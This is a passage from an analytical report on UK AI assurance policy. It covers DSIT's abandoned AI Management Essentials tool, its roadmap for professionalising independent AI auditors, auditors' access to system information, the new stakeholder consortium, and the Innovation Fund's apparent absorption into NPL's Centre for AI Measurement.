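These are reasons to change the tool, but they do not show that DSIT had to abandon it. When the consultation opened, DSIT promised on its consultation page, *AI Management Essentials tool*, to use the feedback to "further refine" AIME, and respondents suggested how. Many wanted separate pathways for different kinds of organisation, which would have fitted easily into the interactive version DSIT already planned. ICAEW proposed starting with a question about whether the firm used third-party tools, and adding "I don't know" and "not applicable" as answers. With those changes, the office manager could have skipped the questions meant for developers and got advice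 on what to ask her vendor.

Respondents also suggested changes to the procurement requirement, such as varying it with the size of the supplier or the value of the contract, and phasing it in. CIPL proposed giving AIME more weight for riskier systems and accepting certificates for international standards in its place. DSIT did not explain why these changes would not work. It dropped the procurement requirement because there would be no tool to require, and it offered no other way to use the government's buying power.

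Still, the decision is defensible. Guidance for small firms that deploy AI is in effect one of the pathways respondents asked for, and probably the one that the most firms need. The favourable responses are also weaker evidence than they look, because many of the most favourable comments came from professional bodies and researchers, while the SMEs that tried the draft for ICAEW doubted that the benefits were worth the effort. Redesigning the form also could not make a vendor disclose its training data.

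But this defence depends on DSIT producing something better, which it does not appear to have done. Neither "AI Govern" nor its companion seems to have been published, either before DSIT was abolished in July 2026 or since. The February response does not mention "AI Govern" and refers only to "any future guidance". The government does offer DSIT's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a workbook for people who design, buy or deliver AI products, but does not present it as AIME's replacement.

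Small firms still have trouble getting information from vendors. In June 2026 the Federation of Small Businesses called for AI "model cards" for small firms, the journalist Emily Clark (2026) reported in *FSB Calls For AI “Model Cards” For Small Firms To Lock In*. She wrote that small firms' concerns about data use, intellectual property and accountability were growing as fast as their use of AI.

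The government's latest help for these firms mainly supports adoption. On 1 December 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced discounts and free training on digital and AI tools from 17 technology and finance companies (*Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses save*, 2026). Small firms can now get some AI tools more cheaply, but the only government questionnaire they have on managing those tools is the 2024 draft, which lacks the ratings and the advice.

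## The plan for independent assurers and its delivery

AIME would have relied on each organisation's account of itself. The roadmap that DSIT published on 3 September 2025, with a foreword by Clark, covers the alternative of paying an outside firm to check. Outside checks would mean that developers were not left "to mark their own homework", according to the UK Government's press release that day, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. But a hospital that hires an assurer cannot easily tell a good one from a bad one. Both will hand over a professional-looking report, and the hospital may learn that the tests were poor only after the scanning tool has missed tumours.

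DSIT identified four barriers behind this problem: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. On quality, it reported that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates in AI assurance. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report as suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools "may utilise metrics that could result in harm". This is a reason to worry about quality, but the figure covers tools rather than British assurance firms, and a bad metric does harm only when someone relies on it.

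DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurers trained their auditors in house because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. The training has to be broad, because someone auditing the hospital's tool needs to understand machine learning, medical regulation and what the tool's mistakes would mean for patients.

Assurers told DSIT that they often could not get enough information about a system to assess it. DSIT also thought the market gave firms little incentive to invest in new testing methods, and public money had not made up for the lack of investment. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a DSIT competition for new ways to audit AI for bias, awarded just over £500,000 to four teams.

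### Three ways to vouch for an assurer

DSIT considered three ways to give buyers a sign of quality. It left out certificates for AI products themselves, so none of the three would show that the scanning tool works.

| Route | What it checks | Best argument for it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professionalisation | An individual's skills and conduct | Buyers can see who is qualified, and newcomers get a career path | It needs training and an agreed scope, and both are incomplete |
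| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Assurers using the same method should give comparable results | It is slow and costly, and can fix a method before experts agree on it |
| Accreditation | An organisation's competence, impartiality and consistency | It comes from UKAS, which already does this in other industries | There are few standards to accredit firms against |

The hospital would ideally want all three, because a qualified auditor can still use a poor method and a careless auditor can misapply a good one.

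DSIT's evidence on the time and expense of process certification came from cybersecurity. A 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms did not take part because of the expense. Small assurers would find the expense hardest to bear, and a method for testing AI could be out of date by the time it was approved. Some of the groundwork exists, as BSI already sells an algorithm-testing service that uses an international standard for assessing bias. But DSIT thought most such standards were too new and too little used to build a certification scheme on.

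There was also a shortage of standards for accreditation, and assurers offer such different services that DSIT doubted it could write one set of requirements for all of them. It suggested that accredited bodies could instead certify an assurer's management system, meaning how the firm is run. This is more practical but provides weaker assurance, because a well-run firm can still use the wrong test.

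DSIT therefore put professionalisation first. This order makes sense because experts can agree on what an auditor should know before they agree on how to measure bias in a scanning tool, and a trained auditor can change her methods as the field changes. But the immaturity of the market counts against professionalisation too. DSIT conceded that it might be premature to set up a regulated body immediately, and that it would be hard to separate the new profession from data science, cybersecurity and privacy. Its first steps were preparatory, with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework to come before certification or registration. It suggested starting with AI auditors, because auditing is relatively mature.

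The model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which was set up partly because cybersecurity had no universal professional standards. The council has a common standard for assessing practitioners' competence, and it divides the field into specialisms so that employers can find the skills they need. AI auditing could similarly be a specialism within AI assurance. The council is a useful guide to organising a profession, but DSIT gave no evidence that it had improved the quality of cybersecurity work, or that organising a profession solves the buyer's problem.

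Starting with individuals also has a drawback, because accreditation is the only one of the three routes that checks whether a firm is impartial. An auditor may be highly qualified and committed to her code of ethics while her employer gets a third of its income from the company that makes the scanning tool. The code can require her to report bad results, but it does not stop the firm from softening them.

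### What an assurer needs to see

Even an excellent auditor can do little with a system she is not allowed to examine. DSIT listed the main things she might need:

- what the system is for and where its limits are
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs
- the algorithm and its parameters (the numbers the model learned in training)
- how the developer monitors and updates it
- documents on how the organisation manages it

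Suppose the vendor of the scanning tool shares only documents. The auditor can check whether the vendor tested the tool on patients like the hospital's, but she has to take the results on trust. If she can also run the tool, she can try it on the hospital's old scans and count the tumours it misses. She may find that it does worse on images from an older scanner. To find out why, she would probably need to see the training data, and perhaps have what DSIT calls "white box" access to the model's inner workings. She also needs the update records, since a new version could make her results obsolete.

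An audit of how a company manages its AI may need little more than documents, while other assurance services need more, so DSIT wanted to work out what each one requires.

Developers may refuse to share information with assurers because they regard training data as a commercial secret, or worry that sharing too much will create security and privacy risks. Some put sales first or do not realise that their system is risky. Others never kept the information in a form they could hand over.

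Some of these problems have practical solutions. AISI, the AI company Anthropic and the privacy software non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where outsiders can evaluate a model without the developer revealing its secrets. Guidelines can help a company that is willing to share information but does not know what an auditor needs, though neither enclaves nor guidelines will persuade a developer to agree to an audit it expects to fail.

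### Voluntary guidelines or a right of access

DSIT chose guidelines. A consortium would map what assurers need, and guidance on good practice would follow. The government would later "explore levers" to put the guidance into effect, but DSIT did not say what those levers might be.

There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Nobody can write a sensible legal duty before knowing what each kind of audit requires, and a broad duty could expose sensitive data for no benefit. Buyers can also demand access in their contracts. A large hospital may well get it, because the vendor wants the sale. A firm of 30 people buying an off-the-shelf CV-screening tool lacks that bargaining power, as do the applicants it rejects.

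New York's experience suggests that voluntary access will often fail. In late 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies how AI and data affect society, worked with the American research group Data & Society to examine the city's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) reported the results, based on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners. They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that made the tools. People in the field also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. British auditors who rely on goodwill are unlikely to get information more easily, since New York's auditors struggled even though the law required audits.

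The same research informed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a paper on how to create third-party auditing regimes, which DSIT cited when it described the access problem. New York's difficulties give DSIT some support, because they show what can happen when a city legislates before the field has settled its definitions. But they also show that a law requiring audits has to make clear who must give the auditor what, and what makes an auditor independent.

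The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), published eight weeks before the roadmap, considered how to professionalise assurance as governments were turning away from regulation. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the institute said that relying on market incentives would require organisations to create shared definitions and practices. This is close to the job DSIT gave its consortium, which the institute later joined. In May 2026, however, the institute warned that many approaches to governing AI still depended on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, and its researchers called for stronger independent scrutiny in public services, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

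Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that even AISI, the government's own testing body, cannot legally compel companies to share their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI's access was interrupted for 17 days. A small assurance company has far less to offer developers than AISI does, so it is in an even weaker position to get access.

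This episode is an imperfect argument for a British law, however. The interruption came from a foreign government's request to companies in its own country, and a British duty might only have forced them to choose between the two governments' demands. AISI also needs access to models before their release, whereas most assurers examine products that a British customer is using or about to buy. A duty would be easier to enforce for those products. It could cover only systems that make or inform serious decisions about people, and let a qualified independent auditor test them under confidentiality rules.

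Assurers' independence needs similar protection. BCS, which leads the consortium, compares AI assurers with financial auditors. But British company law gives financial auditors a right to see a company's records and bars people with certain close ties to the company from auditing it. Neither rule has a general equivalent for AI assurers. A voluntary code could require them to refuse work on systems they helped to build and to disclose who pays them, but assurers could decline to sign up.

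### The consortium's first six months

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on 8 June 2026, nine months after promising it. Emma McGuigan of BCS chairs it. According to BCS, the other founding members are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and the AI standards specialist Adam Leon Smith. techUK leads a separate advisory group for industry, which it says will represent companies that build assurance tools and companies that use AI (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026).

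In its initial one-year term, the consortium is supposed to produce the code of ethics with a registration process, the skills framework and the requirements on access to information. BCS also lists two tasks that were not in DSIT's original brief: making recommendations on data standards and international compatibility, and on how the profession should develop.

The consortium does not appear to have published the code, the framework or the information map yet. techUK described all three as "underway" in its notice for the September 2026 meeting, and the consortium has until June 2027 to deliver them. It still has to consider some basic questions, including whether to certify or register assurers and how to treat people who assure their own employer's systems. The second question matters a great deal because the plan is for independent checks. If an outside auditor and a member of the vendor's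 staff can hold the same title, the hospital will be able to judge an assurer's skills from it, but not her independence.

Some members also have an interest in the answers. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before DSIT adopted the idea, and would be an obvious candidate to run one. BSI sells AI testing and will help decide what skills testers need. Such interests are hard to avoid in a small field, where the organisations that know most about standards also sell services based on them. The founding members do not include a buyer, such as a hospital, which would help balance these interests.

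### The Innovation Fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

The roadmap's main financial commitment was the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, for new ways to find and deal with the risks of highly capable AI. DSIT said the first round would open for applications in spring 2026. The government repeated this word for word in January in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026).

There is no sign that the round opened. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies last updated on 28 July, lists the fund as active but records no round. In September techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

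Most of the money probably went to the new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), shows a deal signed on 21 January 2026 and worth £10.5 million, excluding VAT, over four years from April. When the government announced the centre on 29 January, NPL called it "a cornerstone" of the fund, and Crick also describes it as part of the fund. If the whole £10.5 million came from the fund, it made up 95% of the fund and left £500,000, about as much as DSIT had spent on the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

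Most likely, the fund largely became the centre, but DSIT does not seem to have confirmed this, and there is some evidence against it. With VAT, the contract comes to £12.6 million, more than the entire fund. Narayan also listed the fund and the centre as separate measures in a written answer on 10 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament. Yet a week earlier, when a member of the Lords asked how the government was supporting innovation in AI assurance, Baroness Lloyd named the centre and did not mention the fund (Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026)). It would be strange to leave it out if an £11 million competition were about to open.

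This is a loss for small assurance companies, which could have applied to the fund directly. NPL got its contract without a competition, which DSIT justified by saying that NPL had no competitors for technical reasons and that there was no reasonable alternative. That is convincing for the science of measurement, because NPL is the national measurement institute. It is less convincing for supporting industry and sharing knowledge, which the contract also covers and other organisations could do.

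Still, the centre may be a better use of the money than a round of small grants. An assurer that invents a better way to measure a scanning tool's errors cannot easily stop its rivals from copying the method, so companies will tend to spend too little on such work. Shared methods would also let buyers compare one assurer's results with another's, and would help supply the standards whose absence led DSIT to postpone process certification and accreditation.

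It is too early to judge the centre's research. In September 2026 NPL was still asking which testing problems it should tackle first, with replies due by 9 October, and it scheduled the official launch for 10 November. The published targets are modest, including at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet them without changing how any assurer works. It promised to tell guests at the launch about "future funding and support opportunities" (NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*), so some money may reach companies.

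The programme for that event suggests that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has inherited at least part of DSIT's work on assurance. Narayan was to send a video message, but the government's keynote speaker was Catherine Page, an official at the department who leads on AI adoption and the growth of the AI sector.

The centre's contract averages about £2.6 million a year. AISI received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and HM Treasury announced another £120 million for it in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*). Testing the most advanced models is expensive, and AISI's work on technical standards may help other assurers too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to go further and set requirements for firms that assure AI in critical infrastructure, which UKAS could then certify. They acknowledge that ministers would first have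 to widen AISI's remit.
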